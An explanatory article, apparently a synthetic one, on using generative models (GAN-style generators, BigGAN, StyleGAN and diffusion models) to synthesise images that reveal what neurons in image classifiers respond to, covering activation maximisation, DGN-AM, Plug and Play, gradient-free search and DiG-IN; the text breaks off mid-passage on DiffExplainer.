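# Do images made by generative models help people understand what neurons in a neural network respond to?

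## What is a feature visualisation, and why make one with a generative model?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. It has several layers of small computing units called neurons between its input and output, and researchers have put a good deal of work into finding out what each one responds to. One tool they use is a feature visualisation, an image synthesised to make a chosen part of the network respond strongly. Since 2016, researchers have made many of these images with generative models, which are networks that produce artificial photographs, and some of the results look nearly real.

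The approach has a precedent in neuroscience from the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the study of artificial networks as the same kind of search for a preferred stimulus.

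Much of the early work used CaffeNet, a minor variant of the AlexNet classifier. CaffeNet has eight layers and learned to sort pictures into 1,000 classes from about 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For a given image, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. In the earlier layers, neurons are grouped into channels, and the neurons in a channel apply the same filter at different positions in the picture. The last layer has one output for each class, such as "bell pepper" or "candle". A researcher can visualise a single neuron, a whole channel or a class output, all of which are called units. A feature is the visual property that a unit responds to, and it need not match any of the class labels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel in a near-copy of AlexNet that responds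 to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

### Why not use photographs?

The obvious way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. These are the unit's natural exemplars. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, gave three reasons for synthesising images instead. First, collecting exemplars requires pictures similar to those the network was trained on, and someone studying another team's network may not know what those were. Second, there are so many possible images that even a very large collection may lack the ones that would show what the unit responds to. Third, a photograph contains many things, so when a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may be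 responding to the mower, the grass or both. If an image synthesised from scratch for the lawn-mower unit includes grass, that is some evidence that the unit responds to grass as well.

The photographs that activate a channel most strongly may not show everything it responds to. In the network Yosinski's team studied, one channel responded most strongly to dog faces, and its nine top photographs contained no flowers. But the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in another picture, and the synthetic images partly showed this.

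The lawn-mower argument seems the strongest of the three, but it holds only if the grass appeared in the image because it raised the unit's activation, not because the image-making procedure tends to put grass under lawn mowers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) acknowledge in *Feature Visualization* that photographs still have an advantage, since a dataset contains pictures that activate a unit weakly, moderately and strongly, while optimisation usually produces a single extreme case.

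### Gradient ascent on an image

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues framed the search for a synthetic image as an optimisation problem, which they named activation maximisation. If $x$ is the image, as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on it, the task is to find the $x$ that makes $a(x)$ as large as possible while the network's weights stay fixed. For CaffeNet, $x$ has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers.

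The search starts from random pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust a network's weights during training, can equally well work out how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation. These rates of change form the gradient, and every pixel then takes a small step along it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. The loop repeats until the activation passes a threshold or the allotted steps run out.

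Erhan's team tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and tiny patches of natural images. They constrained the image only by rescaling it after each step to keep its overall magnitude constant. Nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the search can also raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores.

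On large classifiers, the plain procedure gives poor pictures. In an example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, maximising CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output turns random static into another kind of static, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but no person could recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had called such pictures fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used gradient ascent to produce mostly unrecognisable images that the Caffe version of AlexNet assigned to a chosen class with 99.99% confidence, and made other kinds of fooling images with evolutionary algorithms, which need no gradient.

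Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns where to draw boundaries between classes, and in a space of so many dimensions, the region on the bell-pepper side may be far larger than the area that real photographs of bell peppers occupy. Gradient ascent moves deep into that region, and nothing in the objective keeps it near the photographs.

It is less clear why the result looks like fine-grained static in particular. Yosinski and colleagues found that filters for coarse edges in the network's first layer had average activations of about 90, against 5.4 for filters that detect the finest edges. They hypothesised that later layers may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both, and that these weights multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues attributed the static partly to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling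 neighbours, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

### Hand-written priors

An image prior is any constraint that pushes the optimisation towards natural-looking images. The simplest is a penalty $R(x)$ on unnatural-looking images, so that the search maximises $a(x) - R(x)$. Until 2016, researchers mostly wrote such priors by hand.

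Yosinski's team blurred the image slightly every few steps to remove fine static before it could build up. They also shrank all pixel values a little, so that a few extreme ones could not dominate, and set to zero the pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. Each of these techniques had an adjustable strength. The team drew 300 random combinations of settings and, judging by eye, kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles.

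Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and it favours smooth patches. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced it for a related task, reconstructing a picture from a layer's activations, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) extended the approach to activation maximisation. But the setting that removed spiky artefacts from the reconstructions also washed out their edges. Blurring has the same drawback, because edges, like static, are fine detail.

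Jitter shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step. Shapes that activate the unit anywhere therefore keep growing, while patterns that activate it only at one exact alignment gain little. Olah's team credit the technique to *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015).

These priors made images much easier to recognise, but they act mainly on local texture. A CaffeNet image for "bell pepper" made with them may show several scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reduced this duplication by starting from an average of real photographs and biasing the changes towards the centre of the picture. The 2019 survey gives two possible explanations for the scattered pieces, and images made with hand-written priors cannot show which is right. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which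 is enough to tell peppers from other things. Or it may have learned the whole vegetable, but the search fails to show this because it adjusts pixels one by one, which makes adding another patch of skin easier than arranging the existing patches into a pepper.

Yosinski's team suspected that the priors were simply too weak, and suggested that a learned model of natural images might do better.

### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

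Researchers took the learned model from work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes in a list of numbers, called a latent code, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes in an image and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph.

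Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator's weights change so that its output moves towards 1 on real photographs and towards 0 on the generator's images. The generator's weights change to push the discriminator's output on generated images towards 1, guided by a gradient that comes through the discriminator. Goodfellow's team compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. During training the codes are drawn at random from a simple distribution, so the generator has to turn many different codes into plausible pictures. After training, the generator alone makes the images, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes.

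For feature visualisation, the generator goes in front of the classifier. A code $z$ enters the generator $G$, the image $G(z)$ enters CaffeNet, and the researcher records the activation $a(G(z))$ of, say, the "candle" output. The researcher then backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and the generator to the code, and updates only the code. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this basic method in 2016 with a GAN-style generator.

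The result looks like a photograph for two reasons. First, the search can reach only images that the generator can produce, and the generator was trained to produce images that resemble photographs. This excludes most fooling images, however strongly they would activate the unit. Second, a small change to the code alters many pixels together. The codes in the 2016 work had 4,096 numbers, compared with 155,000 for the pixels, and one step can make a whole candle taller where a pixel search would add another fragment of flame.

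A drawback of using a generative model is that it shapes the picture along with the classifier. Olah's team rank learned priors, such as a generator, as giving the most photorealistic results, but warn that the viewer may be unable to tell what came from the classifier and what from the prior. Using a generator also weakens the first argument against natural exemplars, because the generator must be trained on photographs too, though not necessarily the ones used to train the classifier.

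### Methods without a generator

Because of that ambiguity, some researchers kept improving the direct search, and many of the studies that test feature visualisations on people used images made without a generator.

Olah and colleagues describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and search over the strengths of the waves instead of pixels. They rescale the waves so that coarse structure changes more readily than fine detail, and make a similar adjustment to the colour channels. They also shift, resize and rotate the image at random before every step. Their pictures, made for the classifier GoogLeNet, became the standard comparison for later work.

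Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method fails on newer architectures. When they applied it to one of these, a vision transformer, the images had far more of their energy in fine detail than ImageNet photographs do. Their own method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) from its phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural photographs and optimises only the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognise objects.

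*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the goal of maximal activation with that of matching the activations of real photographs. It adjusts an image until its activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those produced by reference photographs, such as pictures of the class in question. This discourages endless repetition of one motif, which would produce more high activations than any photograph does. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the image for a beak leaves out the grass that tends to surround a bird.

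All of these methods use photographic data: the colour treatment in Olah's method, the fixed magnitudes in MACO and the reference images in VITAL. A generator adds much more information from photographs, since it has learned what whole objects and scenes look like, which is why its images are the easiest to mistake for real ones.

At first, researchers also judged success by how real the images looked. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings of their generator method by image quality, and thought that nobody could rigorously measure how interpretable an image is to people. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues instead tested whether images helped people predict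 which of two photographs would activate a unit more. Olah-style images helped, but natural exemplars helped more. A viewer who recognises a realistic picture of a candle may still be unable to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph.

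## How does a GAN-style generator find a neuron's preferred image?

Nguyen and colleagues called their 2016 method deep generator network activation maximisation, or DGN-AM. Two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had originally built its generator to turn a classifier's internal activations back into pictures.

### A generator that inverts CaffeNet

The codes in DGN-AM come from CaffeNet, so they have a meaning before the generator trains, whereas an ordinary GAN's codes are random numbers that acquire a meaning only during training. When CaffeNet processes a photograph, its sixth layer, fc6, outputs 4,096 numbers, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. Layer fc6 is the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers, in which every neuron draws on the whole picture.

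Its training involved three other networks. CaffeNet up to fc6 served as an encoder, which turned each photograph into a code. A shorter section of CaffeNet, ending at a layer called pool5, served as a comparator. Both kept their weights fixed. The third was a discriminator that learned to tell photographs from reconstructions, as in any GAN. The generator had three objectives:

- The pixels of the reconstruction should be close to those of the original photograph.
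- The comparator's activations on the two pictures should be close.
- The discriminator should be unable to tell the reconstruction from a photograph.

A follow-up paper by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tested what some of these objectives contribute. Removing the discriminator made the pictures blurrier. Comparing activations at pool5 gave better pictures than at fc6, which the team attributed to fc6 being too abstract to enforce realistic texture. They also thought that the first two objectives prevented a common failure of GANs, in which the generator learns to produce a few kinds of convincing image and no code produces the others.

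The fc6 generator's training did not provide a rule for drawing codes at random. An ordinary GAN is trained on codes drawn from a known distribution, so any new draw from that distribution resembles the training codes. The fc6 generator was trained only on codes from real photographs, and an arbitrary list of 4,096 numbers may resemble none of them. The search therefore needs some way of staying near realistic codes.

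### The "candle" unit, step by step

DGN-AM looks for the code $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ activates the unit most, after subtracting a small penalty:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \; \big( a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the overall size of the code. For CaffeNet's "candle" output, the search runs as follows:

1. It starts from a random code, which the generator turns into a picture.
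2. CaffeNet processes the picture, and the "candle" neuron in its last layer outputs a score.
3. Backpropagation works out how each pixel affects the score, then continues through the generator to work out how each of the 4,096 code entries does.
4. Every entry takes a small step in the direction that raises the score, while the penalty pulls it slightly towards zero.
5. Any entry that has left its permitted range returns to the nearest limit, and the loop starts again with the new code.

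The search keeps each entry between 0 and 3 standard deviations. The lower limit is 0 because the neurons in fc6 never output a negative number. To set the upper limit, the team ran ImageNet's validation photographs through CaffeNet and measured how much each entry varies. Clipping the entries to this range made the pictures much better. Without it, the search could presumably raise the "candle" score by pushing a few entries to values that no photograph produces and that the generator was not trained on.

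The gradient in the third step is a product of two parts. Writing $x$ for the picture $G(z)$,

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The right-hand factor is the pixel gradient, which fills an image with static when a search follows it directly. The left-hand factor records how the image changes when each code entry changes. Multiplying by it discards the parts of the pixel gradient that call for changes the generator cannot make, including most fine static. The rest corresponds to changes such as a brighter flame or a darker background.

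The team tried random combinations of the penalty's weight, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the one that gave the best-looking pictures. Choosing by activation might have led to different settings, because more recognisable pictures did not reliably produce higher activation. A drawback of choosing by appearance is that it can favour settings under which the generator contributes more to the picture and the classifier less.

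### Why fc6 codes give whole objects

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained generators for several of CaffeNet's layers, and the team compared four of them. Two of these inverted the third and fifth convolutional layers, where each neuron responds to one patch of the picture. The other two inverted the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Searches over convolutional codes tended to give the same fragment repeated across the picture. Searches over fully connected codes gave coherent objects, and the fc6 codes gave the best pictures.

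This is surprising at first, because the generators for lower layers are better at reconstructing photographs. Codes from those layers keep more detail, and when a code comes from a photograph, its entries are already consistent with one another. A search has to create that consistency itself. Each entry in a convolutional code describes a small patch, so the search adjusts each patch without any information about the whole picture, such as whether it should contain one robin or four. An fc6 code describes the number, position and size of the objects, and the generator makes all the pixels match that description. Convolutional codes may also be harder to search simply because they contain far more numbers, a second explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offered.

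The choice of layer seems to affect how the images look to a viewer more than how strongly they activate the unit. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) ran a similar search with generators for different layers. They judged each generator only by the activation it achieved, and several did equally well.

### Other classifiers and hidden units

In the candle example, CaffeNet is both the network under study and the one that gave the codes their meaning. The team also tried the same generator on other networks. It worked well for a network with nearly the same design that had learned to classify scenes instead of objects. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. Either the codes suit only networks similar to CaffeNet, or the gradient deteriorates through so many layers. The experiment could not separate the two explanations,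 but it does show that the clarity of the pictures is not a reliable way to compare two classifiers.

The generator had learned to produce full scenes with whole objects, so it was not obvious that it would work for hidden units, many of which respond to corners, textures or parts. In most cases its pictures agreed with those from an earlier method that used hand-written priors, and had more realistic colour and texture, but faces of people and animals came out badly. For the scene network, the team also compared the pictures with labels that people had given to hidden units after looking at highlighted regions of photographs. The pictures mostly matched the labels and sometimes added to them. For example, a unit labelled as responding to television screens also responded to people on television. This agreement is encouraging, but the team judged it by eye on examples. In a separate experiment,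 they used networks trained on altered photographs to test how much of a picture comes from the generator.

### Units that respond to several kinds of image

A unit may respond strongly to images that have little in common. Activation maximisation tends to miss this variety because different starting points often lead to the same peak in activation. DGN-AM's pictures for "cardoon", a plant related to the thistle, differ in the number of flowers and the angle, but nearly all show a close-up of one plant against a green background. They closely resemble the nine training photographs that activate the unit most. Random photographs from the cardoon class are much more varied.

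Researchers have tried several ways to make the search produce more varied images. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists starting from the average of a group of similar photographs, blocking some of the network's pathways during backpropagation, and penalising a picture for resembling one already made. Each method adds settings that someone has to choose. To penalise resemblance, for example, someone has to decide how different two pictures should be and how to measure the difference.

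Another approach is to activate two units at once. Simply adding the two activations often fails, because the search finds one unit easier to satisfy and ignores the other, so that "bell pepper" plus "candle" gives only a bell pepper. The DGN-AM team therefore added a penalty on the gap between the two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\max_{z} \; \big( a_1 + a_2 - \lambda \lVert z \rVert - \gamma \, \lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert \big)$$

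Here $\gamma$ sets how strictly the two must match. Combining the "piano" and "candles" units gave a candle standing on a piano, and combining "prison" and "candles" gave the outside of a prison at night. The second result may show that the "candles" unit responds to points of light in the dark as well as to wax and wicks, which the single-unit image would not suggest. Other combinations produced creatures that do not exist, such as a small bird with a gazelle's horns, and these images are harder to interpret as evidence about either unit.

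### Plug and Play Generative Networks

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* addresses the lack of variety by sampling from pictures that are both realistic and likely to activate the unit, instead of searching for the single best picture. If $p(x)$ is how likely a picture $x$ is to occur naturally and $p(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence that it belongs to class $c$, the samples should follow the product $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$. A picture that scores well on only one factor, such as a fooling image or a good photograph of the wrong thing, should then be rare.

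The search applies the same idea to codes. At each step, the code changes by the sum of three terms:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1 \big( R(z_t) - z_t \big) + \epsilon_2 \, \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid G(z_t))}{\partial z_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The first term, the prior, moves the code towards more typical codes of any class. $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to recover a code from a copy with random noise added. Given an unusual code, it tends to return a more typical one, so the difference $R(z) - z$ points towards more typical codes. For small amounts of noise, this difference is proportional to the gradient of the log probability, which is what the sampling method requires.

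The second term is the target, and it moves the code towards pictures that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. It uses the logarithm of the class probability, whereas DGN-AM used the raw score. If $l_j$ is the raw score of class $j$, then

$$\log p(c \mid x) = l_c - \log \sum_j e^{\,l_j}$$

so the search raises the score of class $c$ and also lowers the scores of its closest rivals. That helps with similar classes. A picture that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to activate the "impala" unit too, and may not show what sets the hartebeest apart. Earlier researchers had found that maximising the probability itself worked poorly. A likely reason is that its gradient is multiplied by the probability, which is close to zero at the start of the search, and taking the logarithm removes this factor.

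The third term is random noise, added to the code so that the search can move from one kind of picture to another.

Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the three multipliers, as the table shows, with $\lambda$ standing for some small weight.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Prior $\epsilon_1$ | Target $\epsilon_2$ | Noise $\epsilon_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent (fooling images) | Pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
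| Gradient ascent with shrinking pixel values | Pixels | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| DGN-AM | fc6 code | $\lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| Best Plug and Play variant | fc6 code | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-17}$ |

In the second and third rows, the prior only pulls values towards zero. The Plug and Play prior is meant to reflect realistic codes, but the team needed several attempts to find one that worked. An autoencoder for pixels produced pictures that grew blurry and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. A seven-layer autoencoder for fc6 codes produced pictures much like DGN-AM's, probably because it had learned the distribution of the codes poorly.

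The third attempt succeeded by using networks the team already had. The generator turns a code into a picture and the encoder turns the picture back into a code, so together they can serve as $R$. If the search reaches a strange code, the generator still tends to produce a realistic picture, which the encoder then turns into a more ordinary code. The team first trained this arrangement with noise added to the codes, the pictures and the pool5 activations. They later found that training without noise gave better pictures, and that this version could still handle noise of up to about 20% of the average fc6 activation.

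The best variant also used almost no noise during the search ($10^{-17}$). More noise often made the pictures worse and did not reliably help the search move on to new ones. Under the same conditions, including the same tiny amount of noise, DGN-AM stayed on similar pictures for many steps. The learned prior was the only difference between the two, so the variety seems to come from the prior and not from the noise. The procedure is therefore only loosely a sampling method, since sampling in the strict sense depends on noise. The multiplier on the prior also has to be small, because a large one makes the pictures drift towards generic scenes that no longer belong to the class.

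The generated pictures were less varied than real ImageNet photographs and harder for a classifier to recognise. Google's Inception classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the generated pictures, compared with 76.1% of the photographs. On a measure of how similar two images from the same class are, where lower means more varied, the generated pictures scored 0.23 and the photographs 0.10. The comparison with DGN-AM was by eye, though the difference is easy to see in the published examples.

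The method also works for hidden units. The team applied it to unit 196 in the fifth layer of AlexNet, which Yosinski's team had identified as a face detector. They ran ten searches of 200 steps each, which gave 2,000 pictures. They discarded those on which the unit did not clearly dominate the other units in its layer, then drew 400 at random from the rest. These included human faces from many angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets.

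The houses are the most interesting result because someone who had seen only faces would not have predicted them. They do activate the unit, or the filter would have removed them. Running photographs of similar houses through the network is an easy way to check whether they activate it too. Researchers can use a varied set of pictures in this way to form hypotheses about a unit.

### BigGAN and StyleGAN

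Later GANs produce sharper pictures and have differently organised codes. BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, generates images of a requested class at up to 512 × 512 pixels. Its input consists of a list of random numbers and a class embedding, which is a list of numbers the network learns for each ImageNet class. Both feed into many of the generator's layers, so both influence coarse layout as well as fine detail.

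The random numbers in BigGAN's input codes follow a known distribution during training, so a search algorithm can check whether a code is typical. Brock's team found that redrawing any number above a chosen threshold improved individual images but reduced their variety. Clipping in DGN-AM similarly trades variety for image quality, but its limits come from CaffeNet's activations on photographs.

Because the generator's input has two parts, a search can also adjust one while varying the other. *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs* (2019) keeps BigGAN and a classifier fixed and adjusts only the class embedding, so that pictures made with many different random lists all activate the chosen class. The resulting embedding can produce any number of pictures, whereas DGN-AM produces one. An optional term rewards differences between the pictures. The work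 was meant to improve BigGAN's output, not to explain a classifier. For "daisy", a new embedding changed the background from green grass to brown soil. Some researchers have also adjusted the generator's own weights to expose flaws in a classifier.

StyleGAN first converts its random code into an intermediate code, then draws the picture from that. The set of intermediate codes is called W space. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) searches this space, using a StyleGAN2 that produces only faces, to visualise units in a face-recognition network. The search maximises a channel's average activation, with a penalty for moving away from the centre of W, where the most typical faces lie. A stronger penalty makes the faces more ordinary, but they activate the unit less. This generator is a very narrow prior, which suits a network that receives only faces, but the search could not show that a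 unit responded to text or dogs.

The code spaces differ in how evenly the picture changes as a search moves through them. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much the picture changes when the code takes a small step in each direction, using a measure of image difference that approximates human judgements of similarity. In every GAN they tested, a few directions changed the picture a lot and most hardly changed it at all, with differences of five to ten orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, the strongest directions included the way an animal's head faces and its apparent size, while weaker ones altered shading or background. The team also showed generated pictures to 185 people, without reference to any classifier unit. Of these people, 93.5% could see the changes from steps along the strongest directions, and 48.5% could see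 those along the weakest.

For DGN-AM's generator, this means most of the 4,096 numbers are nearly redundant. Wang and Ponce cut the search to 500 dimensions and reached equally high activations in AlexNet. They also found that the strong directions are more consistent across W space than across StyleGAN's original codes. A step that turns a head in one part of W is therefore more likely to have a similar effect elsewhere in W, which should make W easier to search.

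### Searching without gradients

DGN-AM and the Plug and Play method backpropagate through the network under study, so they need its weights, which are not always available. A company may let outsiders submit images to a classifier and see only the scores, and a neuroscientist recording from a monkey's brain sees only how often a cell fires. In both cases, researchers can still propose pictures, record the responses and use those responses to propose better pictures.

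XDream, a program that Xiao and Kreiman evaluated, does this with the fc6 generator and a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random codes. The generator turns each code into a picture, and the unit's activation is the code's score. High-scoring codes are more likely to pass on their entries to the next set of 20, which combines parts of different codes and includes some random changes. After 500 rounds, the program has tested 10,000 pictures on the unit. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses the program with 50 codes per round and keeps the best five unchanged.

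Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on classifier units as stand-ins for brain cells. CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit had an activation of 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, 40.55 for the best of all 1.4 million, and 72.42 for XDream's picture. With the same generator, XDream also beat the best ImageNet photograph for most units in several much deeper networks, except in the early layers of two of them. The fc6 codes can therefore produce strong responses in networks quite unlike CaffeNet, even though DGN-AM's pictures looked worse when it visualised such networks.

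Two alternatives outperformed the genetic algorithm on CaffeNet's fully connected layers but did worse on its convolutional layers. One estimates the gradient by making small changes to a code and measuring how the score changes. The other, natural evolution strategies, scores a cloud of random codes and shifts the whole cloud in the direction that scored best. Real neurons, however, respond differently to the same picture from one showing to the next. When Xiao and Kreiman simulated this variability, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as the alternatives everywhere, and the method based on small changes often failed, presumably because the noise swamped the differences in score.

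Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA, also draws codes from a cloud, but it learns the cloud's shape as well as its position, so that it explores further in directions that have worked well. Wang and Ponce (2022), *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared more than 15 gradient-free optimisers, and methods of this type did consistently well, according to the study's code repository, *ActMax-Optimizer-Dev*. They then designed a variant called SphereCMA that competed well with the original. In 4,096 dimensions, however, the cloud's shape has over 8 million separate values, far too many for CMA to learn from 10,000 pictures. In their 2021 work, Wang and Ponce avoided much of this problem by fixing the shape in advance from the generator's geometry, with small steps in directions that change the picture quickly and large steps in the others. In BigGAN's space,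 this consistently gave higher activations than standard CMA.

Neuroscientists have used the generators from DGN-AM and Plug and Play to find images that neurons in living macaques prefer. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes pictures that resembled monkeys and a nurse the animal often saw. It also describes pictures of eyes, which came from cells that other experiments had linked to faces.

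Gradient-free searches also have the variety problem. Xiao and Kreiman started XDream from ten different sets of random codes and got similar activations from pictures that differed in detail. When they blended the codes of two such pictures, the halfway picture activated units in CaffeNet's fully connected layers less than either original did. This suggests that the pictures a unit responds to may form separate groups, or one group with an irregular shape. They caution that even a diverse set of optimal pictures does not fully describe what a neuron does, and suggest examining all 10,000 pictures from a search, because these include pictures that produced weak and moderate responses.

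## How are diffusion models used for the same purpose?

Diffusion models have become the standard way to generate images, and since 2023 researchers have also used them for feature visualisation. The basic setup is the same as in DGN-AM, except that a diffusion model replaces the GAN-style generator. A text-to-image diffusion model also has more inputs that a search can change, including text.

### From noise and a prompt to a picture

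To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to photographs, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at a time, often over 20 or more steps. Stable Diffusion, which most of these methods use, works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. The text encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns the prompt into lists of numbers called the conditioning, which the denoiser uses at every step.

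Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a version of this process called DDIM. If $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise in it, one step is

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ is close to 0 for pure noise and close to 1 for a clean image. The left-hand formula guesses the finished image, and the right-hand one mixes slightly less noise back in.

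The only random part of DDIM is the starting noise, so the same noise and conditioning always give the same picture. Researchers can therefore backpropagate from a unit's activation through every step and use the gradient to adjust the starting noise, the conditioning or the prompt. The prompt is harder to adjust if it has to consist of real words, because a word cannot change by a small amount.

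### DiG-IN: searching the noise and the conditioning

DiG-IN searches for pictures that activate a neuron by adjusting Stable Diffusion's starting noise and conditioning together, with a separate copy of the conditioning for each denoising step. It also adjusts the conditioning for an empty prompt, which Stable Diffusion uses as a baseline to strengthen the effect of the real prompt. Augustin and colleagues argue against just trying different prompts, because finding one that describes what the neuron responds to is as hard as the original problem.

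The gradient has to pass through at least 20 runs of the denoiser, and their intermediate results do not fit in a graphics card's memory. The method therefore recomputes them as needed, which takes longer. To make fooling images less likely, it also crops each picture at random, adds noise to the crops and averages the loss over them. The random crops have much the same effect as jitter in the older methods.

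DiG-IN's search needs a reasonable starting point. For each neuron, a vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion generates eight images of each object, and the search starts from the conditioning for the object whose images produce the highest average activation. DiG-IN therefore depends on natural exemplars and starts from an object that can be named.

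The team applied DiG-IN to neurons in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier. Four of them respond to water, but each responds strongly to only one kind and weakly to the pictures made for the other three. For at least two of these neurons, the vision-language model's best word was "water", yet ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of water activated them much less than the best training photographs did. DiG-IN's pictures activated them more than those photographs did. The team found similar groups of neurons for reddish sand and for leaves. However, DiG-IN shows only one kind of image that strongly activates each neuron and does not try to list them all.

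DiG-IN can also edit a real photograph to raise or lower one neuron's activation while keeping the main object the same. The team call the results neuron counterfactuals. The method first finds starting noise and conditioning that reproduce the photograph $\hat{x}$. It then locates the object from the parts of the picture that the object's name influenced most, and a segmentation network turns this into a mask $S$, equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. To raise the activation $a$, the search maximises

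$$a(x) - w \, \lVert S \odot (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that only changes to the object count against the edit. A second penalty of the same form applies to the compressed image.

An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, had labelled some neurons as spurious, meaning that they respond to something other than the object in the class name. Editing photographs of fiddler crabs to raise the activation of one such neuron added sand to the background, and editing them to lower it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a lot. A neuron linked to the prairie chicken gave the same result with dry grass. The method used in Salient ImageNet had reached higher activations, but it mostly produced artificial patterns that were harder to interpret.

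As a numerical check, the team measured how much of each neuron's response came from outside the object in the edited pictures. The share was 77–86% for four spurious neurons and 31–50% for four neurons that Salient ImageNet had linked to the object. The team acknowledges that the mask inflates these figures because it restricts the search's changes to the background. But it inflates the figures for both groups, so the difference between them still supports the labels.

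The same search works with other objectives. Augustin and colleagues used it to look for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. A classifier built from CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon" and a waffle a "waffle iron". The team then found real photographs of these things, and the classifier made the same mistakes on them, so the errors were not peculiar to Stable Diffusion's pictures. Researchers could run the same check on a neuron visualisation.

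### DiffExplainer: learning a prompt

A DiG-IN search produces one picture, from one particular starting noise. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for a prompt that works with any starting noise. In its simplest form, the prompt has a single adjustable entry, a list of numbers in the place where CLIP's text encoder expects a word. This is called a soft prompt, because the numbers need not match any real word. For a hidden unit, the search looks for the prompt $t$ with the highest average activation over random starting noise $z$:

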